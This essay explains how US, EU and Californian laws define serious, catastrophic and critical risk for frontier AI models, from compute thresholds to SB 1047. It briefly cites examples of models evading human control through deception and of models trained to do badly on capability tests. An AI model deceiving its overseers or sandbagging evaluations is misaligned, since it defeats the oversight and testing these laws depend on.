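# "Serious" and "catastrophic" risk in legal definitions of dual-use and frontier AI models

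## What a legal definition of a high-risk AI model has to settle

Since 2023, legislators have used the terms "serious risk", "critical harm", "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" for the gravest dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The terms appear in a US executive order of October 2023, the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and several federal proposals, all of which single out the most capable AI models. Each text defines its term in its own way, and the definition can determine whether a company must report to a government or test its models for dangerous abilities.

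Nearly all the models at issue are foundation models, which learn from broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The breadth of foundation models makes them awkward to regulate. A rule on credit scoring can target that use, but the same foundation model may draft leases and debug programs, and its developer may not know everything it can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank on the legal side of advanced AI, gives an early example. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the skill seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing outcomes often matter most, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

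If a model can gain the ability to do arithmetic that way, it might also gain a dangerous ability. This possibility is a main argument for giving the most advanced models, now usually called frontier models, their own legal category. A more practical argument is that few companies can afford to build such models, so a narrow category spares everyone else the paperwork.

The usual legal measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means repeatedly showing the model data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach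 10^26, the figure that recurs in American law. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of that size would cost roughly $70 million.

### Two places for risk wording

A law can use risk wording to define which models it covers. If a statute applies to "any model that poses a serious risk to public health", a developer whose model poses no such risk has no obligations under it. Executive Order 14110, issued in the US in 2023, used "serious risk" this way.

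A law can also determine coverage by some other means and use risk wording to specify what covered developers must assess, report or prevent. For example, California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). "Catastrophic risk" is what the developer must then plan for.

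The same vague adjective causes more harm when it determines whether the law covers a developer at all. A developer who misjudges this either breaks every duty in the law or pays for compliance that nobody required. If a developer knows it is covered and is unsure only what "catastrophic" includes, it at least knows to write the safety plan and can argue about its contents.

Using risk to decide which models a law covers is also circular. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it poses a serious risk, but the legal duty to test applies only to models the law already covers. A developer that never checks its model for weapons-related skills may sincerely believe it is exempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites earlier AI policy in New York to warn that many companies may conclude a rule doesn't apply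 to them if they alone decide whether it does.

### What a definition can measure

Drafters have no agreed definition of frontier AI to adopt. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute, and notes that some people call the term hype. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies five kinds of element in existing legal definitions: technical inputs, capabilities, risk, novelty (which the paper calls "epistemic"), and deployment context. Drafters can combine these elements freely.

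Technical inputs, above all training compute, are the easiest to measure. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips anyway. But it is not always clear what to count. The EU's rules include computation spent on improving a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 it was usually about 1% of the total. That argument is now weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computation a model uses while answering have both grown in relative importance.

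Compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. The Institute's article on compute thresholds cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, three years after a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could match the performance the legislature had in mind with a sixteenth of the computation, about 6 × 10^24. Chips also get cheaper, so smaller companies begin to cross the threshold with models that may no longer worry anyone. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a single threshold can be both over-inclusive, covering models it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive, missing models it was meant to cover.

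A model's capabilities are closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but they are much harder to measure. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and test questions leak into training data. A poor result doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, since the right prompt may still bring it out. A developer that wants to avoid a law could also train its model to do badly on the tests. The results come only after training, which is too late for any rule about how to train the model. However, a capability threshold has a major advantage over a compute threshold, because it remains valid when algorithms improve.

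Some capability definitions have no fixed level. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no numerical threshold, so the boundary moves with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That cutoff updates automatically, but the number of systems it covers depends on the pace of progress. When progress slows, few systems qualify because last year's best is close to this year's, and more qualify when progress is fast.

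A test based directly on risk could, in principle, exempt a very capable but harmless model, which a test based on compute or general capability cannot do. But risk is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler note that estimators have little historical data, must consider an enormous number of scenarios and rely heavily on expert judgment. Risk also depends on who ends up using the model, so no one can fully determine it before release. A phrase such as "serious risk to public health" will be as meaningful in 2040 as it is now, although the same model may pose less risk if defences have improved, or more if more people are trying to misuse it.

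Chemicals law offers a precedent for regulating by novelty. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new. A similar rule for AI would cover poorly understood models until regulators understood them. The definition would stay current as long as somebody maintained the list. But nobody has a way to measure how well a model is understood, so the law would have to appoint an official to decide, probably once the model exists, or use a proxy that developers can check in advance. The figure of 10^26 operations was partly such a proxy. When the Institute wrote, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so regulators would have had no experience with models from larger runs.

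Deployment context mostly means how many people use a model, and which people. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count its users, but one that publishes the model for download often can't. In both cases the number is known only after release, and it can change while the model stays the same. The Institute regards deployment context as a useful supplement to other criteria, but one that is rarely enough to define a high-risk model by itself.

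### How compute came to stand for danger

Lawmakers who write a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute are using training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, break this chain into three links.

The link from compute to "loss" is the strongest. Loss, a technical measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The link from loss to capability is less regular. Skills can seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The link from capability to risk depends on conditions outside the model, including how many people want to cause harm, how strong defences are, and whether a given skill helps attackers more than defenders.

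Errors compound along a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the two ends. Compute and risk would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, so they argue that crude measures should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, and that more burdensome safeguards should wait for the test results. The California report is more skeptical of compute but similarly concludes that, if lawmakers use it at all, it works best as an initial filter.

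### Two invented models

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of test matters. A university laboratory uses 5 × 10^22 operations to train a small model on genetic and protein sequences, and the model becomes very good at predicting which changes make a virus more dangerous. A software company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model on data from which it has removed everything about biology. This model writes excellent accounting software but contains no information about viruses.

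| Test | Small biology model | Large model without biology |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations in training | Not covered | Covered |
| General capability equal to the leading models | Not covered | Covered |
| Expert-level score on a virology benchmark | Covered | Not covered |
| "Poses a serious risk to public health" | Depends on access and on the assessor | Probably not covered |

Whether a definition is over-inclusive depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to prevent biological weapons, the compute test misclassifies both models. If it is meant to monitor powerful systems whose abilities are not yet well understood, the test is right to cover the large model, which may turn out to be good at breaking into computers.

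The capability rows give different answers, so a drafter who chooses "capability" must still choose a specific test. The risk test gives no firm answer for the small model. The risk may be slight if six vetted colleagues use it on a locked server, but it grows if the laboratory publishes the model for anyone to download. How much it grows depends on whether a malicious user could do the laboratory work that comes after the prediction, and competent experts could reasonably disagree about that.

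Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, but the small model would still fall below it by a factor of two. A still lower threshold would cover a great many laboratories, since Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The drafter would also have to say how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological. The danger is plausible, and the Institute's article on compute thresholds recounts how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed tens of thousands in under six hours.

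### Foresight against fair notice

A large advantage of broad wording is that it can cover dangers nobody listed. A statute on models that "pose a serious risk to security" would apply to a kind of attack that no one had thought of when the legislature voted. But broad wording weakens fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell from a law's text whether it applies to them. According to the Institute, without fair notice, cautious companies comply when they don't need to, others break the law by accident, and the public pays for the lawsuits while getting less protection.

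A numerical threshold gives developers much better notice. Arnold and Bernardo observe that models usually differ in training compute by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side of a threshold they are on. They also argue that a threshold is acceptable even if arbitrary, since governments set speed limits even though the choice of 65 miles per hour over 66 is arbitrary too.

The better objection to numerical thresholds is that they become outdated as technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but the metric eventually became useless. According to the Institute, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

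Developers can also get around a compute threshold. Simply training with less compute makes the model worse, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model already trained, and using far more compute when the model is run. None of the compute-threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches a duty to compute used when the model is run. Thresholds also depend on honest reporting, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no regime with an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

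The obvious compromise is to pair a general phrase in the statute with a number that an agency can revise. This helps only to a limited extent, because an ordinary US rule change takes several months to several years, and since 2024 American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that legislatures write the threshold's purpose into the law, so that an agency can change the number without extending it to everyday chatbots. That seems the most useful fix available, because a number would still give notice of what the law covers, and the stated purpose would make changes to the number less surprising.

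### The order of severity words

A defined term in a statute stands for a longer phrase elsewhere in the text, and that phrase determines the term's legal meaning. The Institute therefore warns against assuming that a law about "catastrophic" risk sets a higher bar than one about "serious" risk, even though "serious", "severe" and "catastrophic" describe roughly increasing degrees of harm in everyday English.

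The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets a very high threshold. It defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (U.S. Code, 2022). The enacted definition omits the words "or destroy", which appeared in an earlier version of the bill summarised on ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022) page. The Act uses a separate term, "existential risk", for outcomes that would end in human extinction.

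Even within this one Act, the meaning of "catastrophic" varies. A "catastrophic incident" can be a disaster that severely disrupts life in a single area without threatening civilization. The combined definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" requires consequences "severe enough" to destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilization, so the Act uses "severe" to set the threshold for "catastrophic".

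California's SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. An accident that killed 60 people could meet that definition but would fall far short of the "global catastrophic risk" in the 2022 Act. The definitions differ partly because the two laws place duties on different parties. The 2022 Act tells the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment, with a report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Officials can study threats to civilization on that schedule. SB 53 places duties on companies, which would seldom have to act if the law covered only dangers of that size.

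## "Serious risk" in the US order of 2023, and how it was read until 2025

In July 2023, three months before the White House wrote "serious risk" into an executive order, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed rules for what they called frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the term to very advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" and so pose "severe risks to public safety". The researchers meant risks of major physical harm, or of disruption to important functions of society on a global scale, whether deliberate or accidental. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, one that spreads persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and one that escapes human control by deceiving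 people.

They chose the word "could" because many of the safety practices they proposed would begin before anyone knew what a model could do. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would have applied too late. They believed that no model in use in mid-2023 had such capabilities yet, but that the next generation might.

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and in an appendix they considered how to tighten it. A regulator could judge "severe risk" by the scale and probability of counterfactual harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without the model, but they expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". A simpler option was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations. Some of the co-authors would have preferred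 not to tie the definition to danger at all, because a danger-based test of coverage is circular.

The governments of 28 countries and the European Union used looser wording than the US order when they met in Britain for a summit on AI safety on November 1 and 2, 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The word "even" ranks "catastrophic" above "serious", but the declaration gives no definition or number for either. It had little need for one, because it places no legal duty on any company and leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances. Presumably the loose wording also made it easier for both the United States and China to sign.

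### The risk-worded definition, clause by clause

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

The definition first requires a model trained on broad data that has "at least tens of billions of parameters" and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model also "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data instead of relying on human-supplied labels. The word "generally" makes this condition easy to satisfy, but the others exclude some dangerous software. A narrow drug-discovery tool such as MegaSyn falls outside the definition, however deadly the molecules it proposes. Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow tools, because they thought more targeted laws would suit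 such tools better.

The next clause of the definition requires the model to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to national economic security, or to national public health or safety. In this wording, the risk comes from the tasks. Suppose a bank's security team keeps a model on a locked server and uses it only to find holes in the bank's own software. This model is unlikely to harm anyone. But the order lists finding and exploiting security holes as one of the dangerous tasks, so the model meets the definition if it could do this against a wide range of targets. The definition does not depend on the model's expected harm, which the July paper's appendix had suggested weighing.

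This makes the clause closer to a capability test than the word "risk" suggests, but the order sets no threshold for "high" performance. "High" might mean high compared with an ordinary person, an expert or the best existing model. A model that answers virology questions as well as a second-year student would meet the first standard but not the second.

The definition also covers a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance. This includes a model with dangerous abilities that its developer has suppressed or that nobody has yet drawn out. Someone with a model's weights (the trained parameters) can often change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The order does not state how cheap or quick a modification must be to count as easy. Anderljung and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and better prompting can bring out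 stronger abilities after release. As those methods improve, a model could meet the definition years after release even if its developer has not changed it.

The order gives three examples of serious risk, introduced by the words "such as by". The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Because "such as" leaves the list open, a model could also qualify through a danger the order doesn't mention.

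These examples closely resemble three of the four in the July paper, leaving out only disinformation. The order has no footnotes showing where its wording came from, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters made one change that later caused trouble. In the paper, the model itself evades human control, and a footnote discusses AI systems that deceive their users. The order uses the phrase "permitting the evasion" without specifying who evades control. This wording covers a model that hides its actions from its developer, but arguably also one that helps a smuggler hide from customs officers.

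Under the last part of the definition, a model still counts "even if" its developer gives it to users with technical safeguards against misuse. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents is therefore a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model could help make them. This rule is sensible if safeguards are easy to bypass or someone might steal the weights. It also means that a developer can't take a model out of the category by adding safeguards, although most people would say that safeguards reduce the risk.

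### What the risk wording leaves out

The order sets no minimum number of deaths, financial loss or probability for a risk to count as serious. This leaves unclear whether the term covers a task that might kill ten people in a bad year, or one that has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic.

The order's definition also lacks a general comparison with existing tools. Suppose a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium exactly as well as a textbook in any university library. The task poses a serious risk and the model performs it well, so on a literal reading the model meets the definition, even though it adds no danger. The weapons example implies some comparison because it refers to lowering a barrier, but the order doesn't define the baseline, which could be a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

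The order's definition left out scale, probability and counterfactual harm, the factors that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for a regulator assessing severe risk. The White House may have shared their doubts about estimating these factors. It was also free to omit them because the part of the order that bound companies used a different definition.

### The compute placeholder and who had to report

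Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The companies had to describe their training plans, the security around them, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to set the technical conditions for deciding which companies had to report. Until then, the duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

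Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that, for general-purpose models, the compute threshold was both necessary and sufficient for the reporting duty. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model highly capable of hacking did not have to report it. If another company used 2 × 10^26 operations, it had to report its model even if the model had no dangerous capabilities. Neither company had to assess whether its model posed a serious risk.

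The risk-worded definition and the compute placeholder do not cover the same models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would therefore use roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. It has the "tens of billions of parameters" that section 3(k) requires, but its training compute is less than a hundredth of the reporting threshold. Conversely, a model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences might well fail the "broad data" and "wide range of contexts" conditions, but under the biological threshold its developer would have to report it if training used more than 10^23 operations.

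The order took a similar approach to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers training a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A cloud company cannot tell from a customer's order whether a model will have such capabilities. So, until Commerce decided otherwise, a model was treated as having them if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the size threshold.

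Danger did affect what the companies had to report. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, reports had to include the results of any tests the company had conducted relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. The words "any" and "has conducted" limited this duty to tests already done, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that subject to report.

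### How Commerce turned the order into a draft rule

Commerce first sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule on September 9.

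The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), copies the order's risk-based definition almost word for word, including the sentence about safeguards. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) notes that the rule does not otherwise define "what is a serious risk to security, health, or safety". No further definition was needed, because the duty to notify the Bureau comes from a separate paragraph and applies to anyone "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations.

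This is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's own explanation that the requirements are "intended to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions". The operative text applies only the technical test, whereas the explanation seems to require that the model also be a dual-use foundation model. If a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather, it would have to notify the Bureau, which would then send questions about the company's dual-use foundation models. The company could perhaps reply that it had none, but it would still have had to file the notice, and the Bureau had reserved the right to ask about other things.

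The Bureau specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and that training includes fine-tuning. For computing clusters, it proposed to raise the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and to drop the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological sequences, so the reporting duty does not include the 10^23 threshold. Companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of training runs planned for the next six months and would then have 30 days to answer its questions.

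The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought that the threshold of 10^26 operations was above the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

The Bureau's reliance on the Defense Production Act also changed how the term was read. The Act lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defence, so much of the Bureau's explanation treats dual-use foundation models as something the armed forces need. The Bureau said the government had to know how many companies were building them, whether they were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether it should act to "stimulate development". The last concern it gave was that an adversary might use one to make weapons. Models defined by the risk of the tasks they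 perform well were thus also valued as a military resource, which fits the ordinary meaning of "dual-use".

### Comments on the reporting rule

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, calls compute "a poor measure of AI model risk" because it covers some models that pose little risk and misses some that are risky. The Center wanted the Bureau to set thresholds based on performance and update them as models changed, and it cited draft guidance from NIST as a better starting point.

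A performance threshold would have been hard to fit into this rule, because the Bureau wanted notice of training runs up to six months in advance, when there is no model to test. Anderljung and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a developer should be able to tell whether a rule covers a planned model. A performance threshold could still have worked after training, for instance to decide which companies received the longer set of questions.

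The Center also objected on behalf of open-source projects. Volunteers in several countries may build a model together, and it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the result. The Bureau could do little about this wording, since it came from the executive order. A group of volunteers was also unlikely to reach 10^26 operations, which Anderljung and colleagues expected to cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The problem was more likely to arise for a large company that publishes its weights, because it knows who owns them but can't know who possesses them.

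Other commenters wanted the government to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked for a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could report dangers, and proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Both ideas address the weakness of relying on companies to report on themselves. A worker could disclose a test result that the employer had missed or hidden, and a registry would let officials spot a company that had enough chips for a huge training run but had filed no notice. Palisade Research recommended stronger reporting requirements so that the government could prepare for threats to national security and public safety.

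An agency normally answers comments when it publishes a final rule. The Bureau had not published one when the executive order was revoked in January 2025, so these commenters had received no formal reply.

### Marginal risk in the report on open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, had to apply the same term to a different problem in its July 2024 report on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights makes safeguards easier to remove and is practically impossible to reverse, but it also lets outside researchers study the model and small companies build on it.

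NTIA weighed what it called marginal risk, which has three conditions according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that favours lighter regulation. First, open models must pose a different amount of risk from closed ones. Second, the risk must be greater than the risk from other AI models or from technologies without AI. Third, it must come from future models and add to the risk from those already released. The same conditions apply to benefits.

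Marginal risk supplies the comparison that section 3(k) lacks. A model that explains bacteria no better than a textbook is a dual-use foundation model on a literal reading of the section, but its marginal risk is close to zero, so there is no reason to restrict it. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions on publishing weights or to rule them out for the future. It would consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

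The weakness of measuring marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose a developer publishes a new model every six months, each slightly better than the last at planning cyberattacks. Each release adds little risk compared with the models already available. After five years the total increase is large, and nobody can withdraw any of the ten models. A regulator that looks only at the next release might never see enough added risk to justify acting.

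NTIA saw part of this difficulty. Because the abilities of the best closed models tend to reach open models later, it recommended that the government monitor those closed models and measure the delay, which it called the "policymaking runway". For each danger, officials would choose warning signs and decide in advance what level should prompt a response. That would help, provided officials set the level against a fixed date rather than the latest release. But NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

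The report also criticizes the order's numerical thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the definition, but it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which has enough, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and a personal computer can produce a deepfake video. NTIA accepted compute as a rough first filter and listed ten factors for identifying models that deserve attention, including training data, versatility, the number of users and tested abilities. Another factor is "potential risks", which there means specific uses that cause specific harms.

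### NIST's draft and the objection that everything is dual-use

The executive order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models. NIST's AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. Its recommendations to developers were not legally binding. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the draft recommended that developers assess a model's risk by its capabilities instead of its compute. It also covered preventing model theft and limiting access to model weights.

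In the NIST draft, the risk wording described what developers should manage, and the list of dangers changed again. The table compares the dangers listed in the July 2023 paper, the two relevant parts of the executive order, and the examples that ICLE quotes from the draft.

| Danger | Paper of July 2023 | Order's definition | Order's interim red-team reports | NIST draft of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
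| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological only | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Loss of control | Model evades human control | "Evasion of human control or oversight" | Self-replication | "Deception and obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Yes | Not listed | Perhaps, under influencing "real or virtual events" | Not listed separately |
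| Sexual images of children, and of real people without consent | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The addition of sexual images shows how widely an open list can be extended. Such images gravely harm the people in them, but a small image generator can produce them, and the harm differs in kind from the attacks on national security and public health in the order. The meaning of the entry on deception also changed. In 2023 it described a model that people could no longer control. A guide to misuse is mainly about people who use models to do harm, so readers would naturally take "deception" there to mean fraud committed with a chatbot.

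In its comments on the draft, ICLE objected to the category itself, arguing that "virtually any technological tool can be considered 'dual use'", since almost anything useful can also do harm. It said that the label implies a presumption of harmfulness, that the phrase about evading human oversight would fit encryption and other privacy tools, and that "deception" could cover political parody.

Encryption software does not meet the full definition, because it is not an AI model trained on broad data and does not have billions of parameters. The order also defines its term, so the loose everyday meaning of "dual-use" matters less than ICLE suggests. ICLE's reading of the single clause is harder to dismiss, because "permitting the evasion" doesn't specify who evades whom. For a large language model that meets the data and size conditions, a privacy feature could count as evidence of serious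 risk under that clause.

ICLE had a stronger point when it asked whether NIST's list of dangers was complete. If the list only gave examples, developers might have to search for other risks that nobody had named. The words "such as" create this problem, which is worse for a developer trying to follow guidance than for one counting computing operations.

ICLE proposed instead to base regulation on observed harms or, failing that, on NTIA's marginal-risk approach. Waiting for observed harm works well for frequent, limited injuries, because regulators can learn from early cases how to prevent later ones, but it works poorly for an engineered pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues originally wanted the category for harms so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. Marginal risk is the better of the two proposals, and NIST gave it more attention in a second draft in January 2025.

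### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The rescission ended the legal force of both the 2023 order's risk-based definition and its placeholder compute threshold. Three days later, Trump signed a new order on AI. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, its policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it calls for an action plan within 180 days. It defines only "artificial intelligence", using the same statute as Biden's order, and has no separate category for the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the 2023 order's tasks have since reappeared in similar form in Executive Order 14409 of 2026.

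The revocation did not automatically cancel Commerce's proposed rule, which also cited the Defense Production Act, a law still in force. But it removed the instruction to write the rule and the source of its thresholds. The comment period had closed on October 11, 2024, and the Bureau had not issued a final version by the time of the revocation three months later, so the quarterly reporting requirement was still only a proposal.

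## "Critical harm" in California's vetoed bill of 2024

California's SB 1047 put numbers on the kind of danger that the federal order had not quantified. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least nine amended versions between March and August. The legislature passed the final version at the end of August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

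The bill covered models based on their training compute, and later their cost as well, and used "critical harm" to define what the developers of those models had to do. This division was less clear in the early drafts because they included an exemption for harmless models.

### From either test to both tests

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this version covered a model if it met either of two tests. The first was training compute of more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the federal order. The second was enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Since either test was enough, the performance test could only add models to the category.

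On June 5, Wiener removed the performance test and added a cost floor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended that day, covers a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, the cost floor could only remove models from the category. The table applies both versions of the bill to four invented models, ignoring inflation.

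| Invented model | May text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $60 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, with weaker performance | Not covered | Not covered |

As algorithms improved, the May text would have covered ever smaller models, because they would have been able to meet the 2024 performance standard. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every nine months, a training run costing about $6 million at 2024 prices could have met that standard by 2027. Under the final text, by contrast, cheaper chips would have left ever larger models outside the bill's coverage.

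The May test would also have been hard to apply, because it would have required a developer to compare its planned model with one that nobody had built. A June 2024 committee analysis put the 10^26 threshold at roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, so the developer would presumably have had to extrapolate from smaller models.

People disagreed about whether the cost floor had any immediate effect. The law firm Foley (2024) treated $100 million as the approximate cost of 10^26 operations, and the Institute for Law & AI thought the cost was higher. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a rough estimate of $70 million by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost floor would already have been the stricter test. If prices halved, a developer could use almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations without being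 covered. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, concluded that the 10^26 requirement was effectively "dead".

The final text let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost floor. If the agency had lowered the main threshold to 10^25 operations, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt, however dangerous it was. The agency had to choose thresholds that captured models posing a "significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms", so it would have assessed risk when setting the thresholds, and developers could still have checked their models against a number.

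### The exemption for harmless models

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) relies mainly on the term "hazardous capability," defined as a covered model's ability to enable any of several listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. The bill calls each harm on that list a "critical harm."

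A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. An April draft renamed this the "limited duty exemption". The risk wording therefore helped determine which developers had these duties, and each developer applied it to its own model.

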